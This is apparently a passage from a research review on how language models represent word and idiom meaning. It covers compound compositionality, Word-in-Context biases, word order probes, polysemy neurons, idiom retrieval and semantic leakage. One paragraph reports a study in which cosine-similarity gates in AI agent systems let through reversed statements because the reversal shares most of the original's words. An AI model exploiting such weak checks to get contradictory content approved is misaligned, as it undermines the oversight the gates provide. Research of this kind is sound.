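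Llama 2's correlation between Affinity and compositionality in natural English sentences was 0.17, while the other seven models tested on compounds ranged from 0.51 to 0.58. Without the compounds that share words with their synonyms, Llama 2's correlation was no longer significant. It was probably below 0.11, since a correlation of that size counted as significant in a related table for the same set of compounds. Similarity to the word-by-word replacement should rise with compositionality, and it did in Llama 2 (0.29) but fell in BERT (−0.40). Similarity to random words should not depend on compositionality, and the correlation was not significant in Llama 2 but was −0.58 in BERT.

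Llama 2 differs most clearly from the other models on Scaled Similarity, where it averaged 0.19 for true synonyms and 0.09 for word-by-word replacements. In the other seven models, word-by-word replacements scored higher in natural English sentences. He and colleagues conclude that word-by-word replacements produce higher similarities in all the models, but Llama 2's averages contradict this. Llama 2 differs less clearly from BERT on raw similarity, where the true synonym scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher in both models.

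For *eager beaver*, Llama 2 gave *hard worker* a similarity of 0.66 and *restless rodent* 0.53, while BERT gave them 0.78 and 0.86. As with *grey matter*, only Llama 2 scored the true synonym higher. But random words scored 0.60 in Llama 2, only 0.06 below *hard worker*.

Llama 2 still fails the test. Its Scaled Similarity for true synonyms should be close to 1, but it averages 0.19, barely above Word2Vec's 0.16. Its similarity to true synonyms still rose with compositionality (correlation 0.36). Its Affinity correlation should be clearly negative but is near zero. Llama 2 largely lacks the lexical pattern seen in the other models, but it doesn't show the pattern expected of a model that represents idioms.

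The difference is also smaller in Portuguese, where Llama 2's Affinity correlation in natural sentences was 0.27 and the other models' ranged from 0.34 to 0.43. We also can't credit the English result to a better use of context, because the version of Llama 2 in the study has 13 billion parameters, far more than BERT, and was trained on different text. Either difference could have improved its vectors for compounds.

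### Averaging, layers and dominant dimensions

All these results depend on how the researchers turned a model's internal states into one vector per compound. Averaging the vectors of *eager* and *beaver* might lose an idiomatic meaning that the model represents. In preliminary tests, He and colleagues tried other methods, such as taking the highest or lowest value in each dimension or joining the vectors end to end, and found similar performance. These methods combine the same token vectors, so they can't recover a meaning that those vectors lack.

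In 2021, Garcia and colleagues tried the more radical remedy of learning a single new vector for each compound from up to 500 contexts and adding these vectors to multilingual BERT. The table shows how this changed the correlations between similarity and compositionality in natural English sentences.

| Replacement | Expected | Separate words | Single vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| True synonym | About 0 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
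| One component | Positive | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Synonym of each component | Positive | 0.21 | 0.39 |

All three correlations moved in the right direction. Ordinary text therefore contains information that BERT's usual vectors miss about the compounds. The single vectors didn't solve the problem, though, as the remaining 0.30 shows. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the new vectors also gave BERT extra training on these compounds.

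Having a single vector for each compound makes an even larger difference to static models. In the ratings study, Garcia and colleagues compared each compound's vector in a sentence with its vector out of context, and tested whether the two were closer for compounds that people rated as more compositional. BERT's correlation with the ratings was 0.37. Earlier work by Cordeiro and colleagues had reached 0.73 with Word2Vec by treating each compound as one word, such as *eager_beaver*, and comparing its vector with those of its components. The procedures differ, but the result shows that a static model can capture idiomaticity well when it has a separate entry for the compound. In the replacement test, Word2Vec and GloVe had to build every compound from the entries for its two words, and BERT's similar performance suggests that it did much the same.

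The choice of layers may also matter, since we have seen that cosine similarity in late layers can understate how well a model separates senses. He and colleagues report that individual layers and other combinations followed the same trend as the last four, but they don't publish the figures, so readers can't check whether Llama 2 does better in its middle layers.

Dominant dimensions probably don't explain why the correlation for true synonyms went in the wrong direction. For the compound vectors in natural English sentences, the similarities before and after standardising had a rank correlation of 0.97 in BERT and 0.94 in Llama 2. Since that check left out the other replacements, it only partly answers the objection about dominant dimensions for Affinity.

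### Clues that Llama 2 cannot use

Llama 2 processes text from left to right, so its vectors for *eager beaver* in *Eric was being an eager beaver and left work late* can't reflect the best clue, *left work late*, which comes after the compound. The vector at *eager* depends only on *Eric was being an eager*, so it would be the same if the next word were *student*. That vector makes up about half of the average for *eager beaver*.

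This may be one reason natural sentences helped Llama 2 so little, and the test may underestimate how well the model later interprets the compound. Giving the model each sentence twice would show how much difference this makes.

However, this limit can't explain the general result, because BERT and ELMo use the words on both sides of the compound and still had a stronger correlation in the wrong direction than Llama 2.

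### A study that favours BERT

Joshi (2025), in *The 'aftermath' of compounds*, concluded instead that BERT, a contextual model, reflects human judgements of transparency better than GloVe, a static one. Transparency is how easily people can infer a compound's meaning from its parts. The comparison used 628 established English compounds, such as *teacup* and *butterfly*.

Joshi measured how similar each compound's vector was to the vectors of its parts, such as *tea* and *cup*, rather than replacing compounds in sentences. A model passes if *teacup* is closer to its parts than *butterfly* is to its own. It can pass without placing *butterfly* near any other expression with the same meaning. GloVe also has its own entry for a compound written as one word, so it didn't have to average two words as it did for *eager beaver*. BERT could therefore beat GloVe on Joshi's test and still do no better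 on replacements.

The evidence that BERT did beat GloVe is weak, though. Joshi calculated transparency as

transparency = 3.5 × [cos(compound, first part) + cos(compound, second part)] / 2

and compared the results with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. For different types of compound, the human averages ranged from 4.04 to 4.93, BERT's from 3.31 to 4.25 and GloVe's from 1.62 to 3.16. BERT's values are closer to the human ones, but a model can achieve that just by having crowded vectors, which raise all the cosines. GloVe's averages put the three types of compound in the same order as people's did. The formula also can't produce a value above 3.5, so BERT's values must have come from some other calculation.

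The correlations that Joshi cites in BERT's favour relate its transparency values to other properties of the compounds, rather than comparing the model directly with people. One of these properties is predictability, a rating of how well a reader can predict the meaning from the parts. Its correlation with transparency was 0.73 for people, 0.31 for GloVe and 0.10 for BERT, so GloVe was closer to people on this measure. For direct comparisons with human ratings, Joshi reports only that his results matched those of a 2023 study by Lars Buijtelaar and Sandro Pezzelle. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) summarises that study as showing that BERT resembled human intuition, especially with enough context. The 2023 study would support Joshi's conclusion better than his own figures do.

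### Newer models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and much more capable models have appeared since. Nagar and colleagues tested more recent embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, although they didn't replace compounds in sentences. They took 8,956 compounds such as *bookstore* and *hotdog*, added the vectors of the two parts, and measured how similar the sum was to the compound's own vector. They compared these similarities with those between random pairs of compounds, using a measure that is 0 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution and rises towards 1 as the distributions diverge.

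| Model | Similarity between sum and compound | Separation from random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Google | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI | 0.61 | 0.82 |

BERT has the highest similarity, but its random pairs are often almost as similar. In the newer models, adding the parts predicts the compound much better than chance. This works equally well for 10,000 invented compounds such as *zoodough*, with an average similarity of 0.86 in Mistral's model. Invented compounds have no established idiomatic meaning for a model to learn, so if existing compounds are just as close to the sum of their parts, the newer models may also rely heavily on component words. However, the average could hide lower scores for the idiomatic compounds, and the models had no sentence from which to infer the meaning.

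He and colleagues could test OpenAI's older embeddings only on whole sentences, and the results were more mixed. In natural English sentences, similarity rose with compositionality when the compound was replaced by one of its components (a correlation of 0.37) or by synonyms of each component (0.21), and there was no significant correlation when it was replaced by random words. These results are as expected. But similarity also rose with compositionality when a true synonym replaced the compound (0.41), although there should have been no correlation in that case.

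Researchers can use questions to test models whose internal vectors they can't access. He and colleagues asked Gemini Pro and ChatGPT 4 five questions about idioms and compared the replies with published answers from GPT-3. One question was whether someone who is "all at sea" with a maths assignment is making progress or is lost. GPT-3 answered that the person was making progress, while both newer systems answered that the person was lost. GPT-3 missed the idiomatic meaning in most of its answers, and ChatGPT 4 interpreted all five idioms correctly. Five familiar idioms are too few to measure progress, and a model could have learned each as a fixed phrase. The correct answers also don't show whether ChatGPT 4's vectors would pass the replacement test, since a model may work out an idiom's meaning after the position where the researchers take its vector.

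## Separating shared words from shared meaning

*Music journalist* and *music reporter* share both a word and a meaning, so a high similarity between their vectors could come from either. Researchers can separate the two by hiding or rearranging some of the words, comparing pairs that share only a word with pairs that share only a meaning, or setting a task in which relying on shared words leads to mistakes.

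### Hiding the target or the context

In the Word-in-Context (WiC) benchmark, models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. One item pairs *Room and board* with *He nailed boards across the windows*. *Board* means meals in the first and planks in the second, so the right answer is "false".

Both sentences of every item contain the target, so the target alone should not reveal the answer, but the context might reveal a lot. In *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021) trained and tested BERT on complete items, on items with the target hidden, on the target alone, and on items with everything hidden, where it could learn only how often each answer was right. With the target hidden, BERT answered 65 per cent of WiC items correctly and people answered 61 per cent. The human figure comes from two annotators with 100 items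 each, so the four-point difference means little.

How much the target adds is more informative. Liu and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

context bias = (score with target hidden − score with everything hidden) / (score on complete items − score with everything hidden)

A value of 1 means that the context alone accounts for everything the model learned from the input. BERT averaged 1.06 over three training runs on WiC's validation items, so including the target word didn't help.

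People gained much more from the complete items. The clearest figures come from AM²iCo, a related dataset that pairs an English word in context with a word in another language, here Chinese. It includes items that penalise a model for using the context alone. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| | Target hidden | Context hidden | Complete items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69.0 | 68.5 | 87.9 |
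| BERT | 66.0 | 61.0 | 71.0 |

BERT scored 3 points below people when the target word was hidden, 7.5 points below when the context was hidden, and 16.9 points below when both were visible. If we take 50 per cent as the score with everything hidden, the context bias is 0.50 for people and 0.76 for BERT. BERT's main weakness on this task was therefore combining the word with its context.

People need to see the target word because several words may fit the gap. One WiC item pairs *Google represents a new breed of entrepreneurs* with *The breed of tulip* and is labeled "false", meaning that *breed* has different senses in the two. With *breed* hidden, an annotator guessed *type*, which means the same in both, and answered "true". BERT answered "false" whether the input contained *breed*, the gap or *type*.

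Liu and colleagues found 11 items in which a person's guess was valid but changed the correct answer. BERT kept its original answer in seven. The sample is tiny and includes only items on which BERT and the annotators had disagreed. But it tests something the masked scores can't, because a model trained without the target may rely on cues it would otherwise ignore.

The target word alone can also unintentionally reveal the answer. In a German version of WiC, a word had the same correct answer in 87 per cent of its items on average. BERT achieved a ratio of 0.90 when trained on the target words alone, so it could do well by memorising which words usually had the answer "true".

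Newer models make a different kind of error. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, asked six open models from the Llama 3, DeepSeek and Mistral families whether 20 ambiguous words had the same meaning across sentences. The models answered "false" 69 per cent of the time, although only half the items were false. They were right on 94 per cent of the false items but only 56 per cent of the true ones. If the shared word had misled them, they would have answered "true" too often.

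Listing the possible senses in the prompt raised average accuracy from 74.9 to 81.0 per cent, and asking for an explanation as well raised it to 84.9. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek, reached 96.1.

Many of the errors came from disagreement about how finely to divide meanings. One model classified a social club and a decision-making body as different senses of *club*, but in the official answer they were the same sense. In a second dataset with finer distinctions, annotators reviewed 140 apparent errors and judged the model correct in 76. A wrong answer on WiC is therefore weak evidence that one of these models misunderstood the context. Zhou and colleagues didn't hide the target words, so we don't know whether the newer models combine a word with its context better than BERT.

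### Removing all the nouns or verbs

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, removed entire word classes from GLUE, then a standard set of English-language benchmark tasks. They trained the smaller RoBERTa model on each task and tested it on sentences with either the nouns or the verbs removed. The first four rows of the table show accuracy, and the last two show correlations multiplied by 100.

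| Task | Original | No nouns | No verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive? | 94.6 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| Are two news sentences paraphrases? | 88.7 | 82.4 | 85.5 |
| Are two questions duplicates? | 91.3 | 72.6 | 86.0 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 92.6 | 71.0 | 87.4 |
| How similar are two sentences? | 90.1 | 56.1 | 85.5 |
| Is a sentence acceptable English? | 64.1 | 17.8 | 4.3 |

The remaining words often gave RoBERTa enough information to classify the text. Without its nouns, one negative review became *an unclassifiably awful in - and*, which still contains *awful*. Of the news pairs that RoBERTa classified correctly without nouns, 76 per cent still contained a pair of words with similar meanings. RoBERTa could also guess 15 per cent of the tested nouns when all the other nouns were missing, and 31 per cent of the tested verbs when all the other verbs were missing.

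The sharp drop in the last row is less informative because removing the verb from an acceptable sentence usually makes it unacceptable, so the original label is no longer correct.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They show that a model could score highly on several well-known tasks without using the whole sentence. They don't show that RoBERTa ignored nouns when it had them, since removing the nouns lowered its scores by 19 to 34 points on three of the tasks.

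### Who chopped whom

Readers can guess who did the chopping from the words *chef*, *chopped* and *onion* in any order, so *The chef chopped the onion* is a poor test of whether a model uses word order. *The onion chopped the chef* is a much better test because its word order contradicts that guess.

In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn’t care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) used such sentences to find where word order begins to matter in BERT and GPT-2. For each layer, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a noun's vector whether the noun is its verb's subject or object. The training data were 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary text.

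For nouns in their expected role, such as a chef who chops, the probe was accurate from the start because the word's fixed vector already indicated that role. For nouns in an unexpected role, the early layers reflected the word's usual role. The probe improved gradually over the first half of the network and became accurate only after the middle layers. An average over all nouns hides this gradual improvement because most nouns in ordinary text have their expected role.

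The researchers then swapped the subjects and objects of natural sentences. In the higher layers, the probe usually identified the roles correctly both before and after the swap. Word associations can't explain this result because the two versions contain the same words.

A probe might still succeed by detecting that subjects tend to come early. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues shuffled the words in sentences, moving none more than two places. Probes trained and tested on these sentences did little better than chance on nouns in unexpected roles, so a word's approximate position isn't enough to identify its role. However, the model may not use the information a probe finds in its vectors.

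Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared whole sentences instead of single nouns. They tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, a left-to-right model with 8 billion parameters, on 94 sets of sentences like these:

| Sentence | Relation to *The lawyer saved the author* |
|---|---|
| *The author was saved by the lawyer* | Same event, passive |
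| *The author saved the lawyer* | Same words, roles reversed |
| *The attorney rescued the writer* | Same event, near-synonyms |

In all four models, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive was, but people rated the passive as closer. In the models, the reversed sentence was also closer than the version with near-synonyms, which suggests a strong effect of shared words. Denning and colleagues had standardised the dimensions, so a few very large values can't explain the results.

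They conclude that syntax affects the vectors more than roles do. However, the passive adds *was* and *by*, while the reversed sentence uses exactly the original words, so lexical overlap could account for part of that result too.

A second experiment used 12 sentence structures, such as *It was the woman who the man gave the milk to*. A classifier used the vectors of two sentences to predict whether the same person was the giver in both. Its accuracy was mostly below 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But accuracy reached 79 per cent with one of BERT's attention heads, the components that compute how strongly each position draws on the others. BERT therefore computes something about who gave the milk to whom, but very little of it shows in the sentence vector.

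This is compatible with the results for single nouns. A noun's vector can contain its role even if the vector for the whole sentence doesn't, and averaging the word vectors can remove that information. Suppose a model marked roles by adding one fixed vector to every subject and another to every object. *The lawyer saved the author* and *The author saved the lawyer* would then have identical averages, although each noun's vector contained its role.

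### Same word or same meaning

A factorial design tests every combination of two factors. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, published in April 2026, crossed words with meanings for 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | *bank* (lender) in two sentences | *bank* (lender) and *bank* (riverside) |
| Different word | A word and its synonym | Two unrelated words |

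Ait Hou and Hwa measured neurons, the units in the network that processes each position's vector after attention. Some researchers take a neuron that responds to both lenders and riversides as evidence that the model has compressed two unrelated concepts into one unit. Ait Hou and Hwa suspected that many such neurons instead respond to the word *bank*, which can mean either.

In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activity was more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. To compare the two effects, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated

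R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both − neither)

where each term is the average similarity for that kind of pair. R is easy to misread as the share of the overlap that comes from the word. If sharing a word adds an amount W to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds M, then

R = (W − M) / (W + M)

and the word's share is (1 + R) / 2. R was 0.45 in the largest Llama model, so the word contributed about 73 per cent of the combined effect. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which corresponds to a fall in the word's share from 87 to 65 per cent.

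The design probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a word. Seven of the nine models process text from left to right, so their activity at the target word couldn't reflect clues later in the sentence. Few synonyms have exactly the same meaning, which also lowers the similarity for pairs that share only a meaning. Still, BERT and ELECTRA, which use the words on both sides, gave the same result.

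Two occurrences of a word also start from the same fixed vector. When Ait Hou and Hwa calculated R from these vectors alone, it was already between 0.71 and 0.89. They note that R rose slightly in the first layer of the left-to-right models, but in GPT-2 it had fallen below its starting value by the second layer. The later layers therefore reduced the advantage of the shared word but did not eliminate it.

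The study shows that a neuron's response to two senses of a word is weak evidence that the neuron combines unrelated concepts. Such a response also doesn't show that the model confuses the senses. A classifier that used all the neurons in a layer of GPT-2 identified the sense of 20 ambiguous nouns with 88 per cent accuracy. Fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons distinguished sharply between two senses, but disabling some of them lowered GPT-2's accuracy at predicting words that fitted the sense from 73 to 65 per cent. Disabling the same number of neurons that didn't distinguish the senses lowered it by less than one point. A model's activity for two senses can therefore overlap widely even when it makes different predictions for them.

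Varying shared words and shared meaning independently can also reverse a conclusion about whole sentences. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examines AI agent systems that use a cosine threshold to check whether two texts agree. People usually reverse a statement with a small edit, such as adding *not*, but a full restatement may use almost entirely new words. In the study's texts, about 72 per cent of the distinct tokens in an original and its reversal appeared in both, compared with about 6 per cent for an original and its restatement.

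The reversal changed the vector less than the restatement did in all 180 comparisons that did not control for lexical overlap. When lexical overlap was held constant, this effect disappeared or went the other way, and the reversal changed the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The vectors reflected the change in meaning, but a larger effect of shared words had hidden it. Denning and colleagues' comparison of passive and reversed sentences would benefit from the same control.

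### A search task with misleading matches

Search systems often compare the vector of a query with the vectors of documents. *IdioLink* (Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, May 2026) presents a search task in which shared words can lead to the wrong document. The task covers 107 expressions with both literal and idiomatic uses, and has 10,700 short documents and 2,140 queries.

For example, if a query describes someone who *breaks the ice* at a tense meeting, the relevant documents include documents that use the phrase idiomatically, copies of those documents with the phrase replaced by an explanation, and independent texts that express the same idea in other words. A document about a ship breaking the ice is a distractor. If the query is about a ship, only documents that use the phrase literally are relevant.

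The researchers tested 24 embedding models with up to 9 billion parameters, along with BM25, a traditional method that matches words and gives rare ones more weight. R-precision is the share of relevant documents among the top R results, where R is the total number of relevant documents. The second measure, nDCG@10, covers the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. Each row of the table gives the best score on each measure, and these scores sometimes come from different models.

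| Method | R-precision | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, whole query | 36.0 | 59.1 |
| BM25, phrase only | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| Embedding models, whole query | 37.5 | 58.9 |
| With an instruction to match the phrase's meaning | 52.8 | 75.5 |
| With the vector of the phrase in its sentence | 56.0 | 74.6 |
| With both | 59.1 | 78.5 |
| After training on similar items | 60.7 | 85.5 |

In the ordinary setting, with the whole query and no instruction, no embedding model beat BM25 on the first ten results. The queries and documents cover ten subjects, such as politics and medicine, and Golan Hashiloni and colleagues conclude that the models relied on similarity of topic as well as lexical overlap. Using only the phrase's vector reduced the reliance on topic and improved most models' scores.

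A useful baseline for the R-precision scores is a system that finds the phrase but can't tell its idiomatic uses from its literal ones. For each expression, 60 documents contain the phrase, 20 idiomatically and 40 literally. An idiomatic query has 60 relevant documents, so the system would fill the top 60 places with the documents containing the phrase, and only the 20 idiomatic ones, or 33 per cent, would be relevant. A literal query has 40 relevant documents, and about two thirds of the system's top 40 would be relevant. Half the queries are of each kind, so the system would average 50 per cent. BM25 scored almost the same with the phrase alone, at 49.2, and only seven of the 24 embedding models beat that score even with both the instruction and the phrase's vector.

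A system that separated literal and idiomatic uses perfectly but never recognised a paraphrase would score about 67 per cent, with 100 on literal queries and 33 on idiomatic ones. The best trained model scored 60.7. The published averages don't show whether it mostly missed paraphrases or mostly confused the two uses. Separate scores for each type of document would show this. Some of the errors may also come from the data, because Gemini models wrote the texts and people checked or corrected only about 28 per cent of them.

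### One wrong letter

Two texts can also have the same meaning when they are written slightly differently. Most readers would recognise *contelders* in a sentence about a title fight as a misspelling of *contenders*. But BERT's tokenizer splits *contenders* into *contender* and *s*, and *contelders* into *con*, *tel* and *ders*, so the two words share no tokens.

In *Semantics or spelling?*, Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024) replaced one random letter in each of about 69,000 words and compared each word's vectors before and after the change in BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa, XLNet and BLOOM. They measured similarity with rank correlation, which limits the influence of very large values in the vectors. For words that the model normally handles as a single token, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.5 without context and averaged about 0.5 with 100 words of context. For words made of many tokens,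 it approached 1.

Context made the vectors clearly more alike in BERT and XLNet but had almost no effect in RoBERTa, BLOOM and the larger versions of GPT-2. The written form therefore still strongly influenced the last layer, even when the surrounding text was identical.

Matthews and colleagues conclude that a word loses 40 to 60 per cent of its "semantic identity" when one letter changes. That goes too far, because a correlation of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the meaning is missing. They also didn't measure the correlation for synonyms or unrelated words, which would help to interpret the figure. Some random changes turn one real word into another, such as *bank* into *bark*, and in those cases the vector should change. Testing whether the models' predictions or answers change after a misspelling would show more directly whether the models still recognise the word.

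## Which words in the context the model uses

In *She liked the marinated lamb*, the word *marinated* shows that the lamb is meat. A model that uses *marinated* as the cue should still do so when other words come between it and *lamb*. It also should not be affected by words that are associated with one meaning of *lamb* but describe something else, such as *farm* in *On the farm she liked the marinated lamb*. A model that responds to any associated word nearby can interpret the first sentence just as well. To distinguish between these models, researchers have to find out which words affect a model's vectors and predictions.

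### Related words that help or distract

People respond faster to *pilot* after *airplane* than after *table*, an effect that psychologists call semantic priming. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT’s Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, tested whether BERT shows something similar. They put a single word and a full stop in front of a sentence with a blank, such as *I want to become a ___*, and calculated

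facilitation = log₂ [p(target after related word) / p(target after unrelated word)]

A value of 1 means the target is twice as probable after the related word as after the unrelated one. A negative value means the related word makes the target less probable.

The researchers took 2,112 sets of words from human priming experiments, each with a target, a related word and an unrelated word, and tested every set in 11 contexts. One context gave almost no information about the missing word. The other ten ranged from weakly to strongly constraining, measured by the probability BERT gave its top prediction when nothing came before the sentence. Related words helped BERT predict the target most in the uninformative context, and the effect shrank as the sentences became more constraining.

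Some of this decline was inevitable, because if a target already has a probability of 0.89 after the unrelated word, the related word can add at most 0.17 to the score. But in constraining sentences the related word often made the target less likely. When BERT's top prediction had a probability above 0.7, a related word raised the target's probability in the smaller BERT in fewer than half the cases. In a sentence about a young artist who spent many hours a day ___, *painting* had a probability of 0.79 after *champagne* but only 0.10 after *drawing*, a facilitation of about −3, and *drawing* replaced it as the top prediction. *Pork* had a less obvious effect in a sentence about a breakfast of eggs, ___ and toast. *Bacon* had a probability of 0.78 after *meteorite*, but after *pork* it dropped out of the top five, and the top prediction was *eggs*.

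Misra and colleagues conclude that BERT relies on single associated words when the context provides little other information. This is evidence against the simplest account, in which every associated word adds a fixed amount to the target's probability. It doesn't show that BERT used the meaning of the constraining sentences, because *eggs* and *toast* are themselves associated with *bacon*. The distraction also may not occur with words inside a sentence, since a lone word followed by a full stop is unusual text.

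### What a vector records about its neighbours

Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, trained classifiers to predict a property of one word from the vector of another. In *The lawyer questioned the judge*, for example, a classifier might use the vector for *questioned* to predict whether the subject is singular or plural. The properties were the number, gender and animacy of the nouns, and the tense and type of the verb. Control classifiers trained on GloVe vectors scored at chance except when given the vector of the word being asked about, so any success with other words' vectors had to come from context.

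In BERT, ELMo and the first GPT, a word's vector contained a lot of information about other words in the sentence. In GPT, the vector of every word after the subject, including the second *the*, revealed the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly. BERT's vectors revealed number and animacy about as well, but those for words other than the subject revealed its gender only about 75 per cent of the time. The results were similar in longer sentences such as *The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge*. When a classifier had to pick the subject out of 30 candidate nouns, it did much better than chance but made many mistakes, so the vectors recorded general features of a neighbouring word better than its identity.

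These older models spread information about the subject to words whose meaning doesn't depend on it, which still matters for interpreting tests. If the vector for *the* encodes that the lawyer is singular, then finding information about *marinated* in the vector for *lamb* is weak evidence that the model used *marinated* to interpret *lamb*.

### Attention heads that find the cue

Attention weights are a more direct measure, because they show how strongly the model draws on *marinated* when it processes *lamb*. Rivière and Trott tracked these weights in two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters, using copies the developers had saved during training. In the RAW-C sentences they used, the cue comes directly before the ambiguous noun. For every attention head, they measured the weight from the noun to the cue and checked whether it rose as the model's vectors came to match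 human ratings.

The links formed early in training, as both the attention weights and the match with human ratings in the small model changed sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000. By step 2,000, after about 4.2 billion tokens, the small model had almost reached its final score, while larger models went on improving. Two of the small model's heads in layer 3, which Rivière and Trott call (3,1) and (3,2), followed this timing closely. At the end of training, an average of 76 per cent of (3,2)'s attention weight was on the cue.

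The timing alone is weak evidence, because the small model developed other abilities at the same point, such as preferring *wooden beam* to *beam wooden*. The cue is also always the previous word in these sentences, so a head that simply attends to the previous word would appear to have found it. The researchers therefore compared each head's weight on the cue with its weight on previous words in general. They also moved the cue farther back, as in *friendly sort of lamb*, and changed its part of speech. In *He swung the bat*, a verb determines the noun's meaning, and in *The promise was broken*, a noun determines the verb's.

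| Head | Cue directly before the noun | *sort of* in between | Cue is a verb or a noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1), small model | Tracks the cue | Tracks the cue | Mostly loses it |
| (3,2), small model | Tracks the cue | Switches to *of* | Loses it |
| (1,7), larger model | Tracks the cue | Tracks the cue | Tracks the cue |
| (1,14), larger model | Tracks the cue | Tracks the cue | Tracks the cue |

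Head (3,2) thus mainly attends to the previous word. It gave the cue more weight than it gave previous words in general, but those include words like *the*, so it may just give more weight to adjectives. An uninformative adjective, as in *the nice lamb*, would be a better comparison. Head (3,1) still attended to the cue when *sort of* came in between, but mostly did not when the part of speech changed. Other heads in the small model, mostly in layer 6, then linked the target to its cue, with almost entirely different heads for verbs and nouns. In the larger model, several heads still attended to the cue under every change.

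The part-of-speech test also moves the cue, since *the* separates *swung* from *bat*. This could explain why (3,2) failed, but not why (3,1) did, because (3,1) had worked with two intervening words.

To test whether the heads mattered, Rivière and Trott disabled them by overwriting the parameters that direct their attention. In the small model, setting these parameters to zero in (3,1), (3,2) or both lowered the share of variation in human ratings that the model explained by about 3 percentage points more than doing the same to other heads in layer 3, a large loss given that the model explains only 15 per cent. Disabling (3,1) did more damage early in training and disabling (3,2) did more later, so the small model seems to have ended up relying on a head that attends to the cue largely because it is the previous word.

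In the larger model, disabling the most adaptable heads lowered performance by only about 0.1 points on average and made no clear difference in the best layer. The larger model has 384 heads and the small one has 24, so other heads may do the same job. However, the researchers disabled heads only for the original sentences, and an adaptable head should matter most when the cue has moved. They also point out that they didn't test unambiguous nouns, as in *marinated pork*, so the heads may link any noun to its modifier, whether or not the noun is ambiguous.

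Nine more versions of the small model, trained from different random parameters, developed their links at about the same time. The head with the strongest link was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest.

### A cue in the vector and a cue in the prediction

A cue can shape a vector without affecting the prediction. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) measures both effects in BERT and GPT-2, using Wikipedia biographies that contain two to six cues to a person's gender. In the biography of the actor Ron Masak, the cues *Ron*, *Masak*, *actor* and *He* come before the pronoun *his*, which the model has to predict.

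Both measures change a word's value vector, which holds the information that other positions receive when they attend to that word. In the first, called Value Zeroing, the researchers set the value vector to zero and measured how far the vector at the predicted position moved. In the second, a form of activation patching, they replaced it with one from a version of the text with the genders reversed, such as *actress* for *actor*, and calculated

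effect on prediction = p(correct pronoun) − p(correct pronoun after the replacement)

The two measures mostly agreed. BERT relied most on the first cue and GPT-2 on the later ones. The Value Zeroing results stayed the same when *he* or *she* replaced the person's name, so BERT relied on the first position regardless of the kind of word there.

The two measures gave different results for GPT-2 when a text had only two cues, the first name and the surname. The nearby surname contributed more to the vector, but replacing the first name had more effect on the predicted pronoun. We should expect this, because the first name helps to predict the pronoun, while a surname like *Masak* doesn't indicate gender, and neither do the replacement surnames, *Walker* and *Willinsky*.

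Raw attention weights showed no clear pattern in the same texts. This is a reason to trust the experiments in which Rivière and Trott disabled attention heads more than the attention scores they used to find those heads.

The cues in these biographies generally point to the same answer, so the study can show which of several helpful cues influences a model most, but not whether the model can ignore a misleading one.

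### Words about someone else

*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) introduced the term semantic leakage for cases where an unrelated word in a prompt unduly influences the text a model generates. The title refers to an example in which the prompt says a man likes yellow and GPT-4o writes that he drives a school bus. The man's tastes could be considered fair evidence about him, though, since the prompt was describing him.

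*Guilt by Association* (2026) tested that defence by changing whom the word describes. One version of the prompts took the form *Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is*, a second asked about Michael's favourite food instead, and a third replaced the names with pronouns. Each version had 246 prompts. The irrelevant word, such as *koalas*, still influenced the models' answers when it described a different person. Some of this influence may be reasonable, because people also expect neighbouring sentences to be connected. People's answers to the same prompts would show how much.

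### Familiar words with new definitions

A text can also give a word a meaning that conflicts with its usual associations, much as a sentence can call for the literal reading of a familiar idiom. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used a test modelled on the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word itself names another colour. One prompt says that a glossary defines *doctor* as *forest* and asks for a word related to *doctor*. By the glossary the answer is *forest*, while the usual association is *hospital*. A neutral version defines a word with weak associations, such as *class*, as *forest*. The two possible answers stay the same, so Wang could calculate

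S = log p(*forest*) − log p(*hospital*)

interference = average S in neutral prompts − S in the conflict prompt

For this item, a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had an S of 8.03 in the conflict prompt and an average S of 16.64 in the neutral prompts. The interference of 8.61 is large, but at an S of 8.03, *forest* was still about 3,000 times as probable as *hospital*. The model followed the definition, but with less confidence than when no old association conflicted with it.

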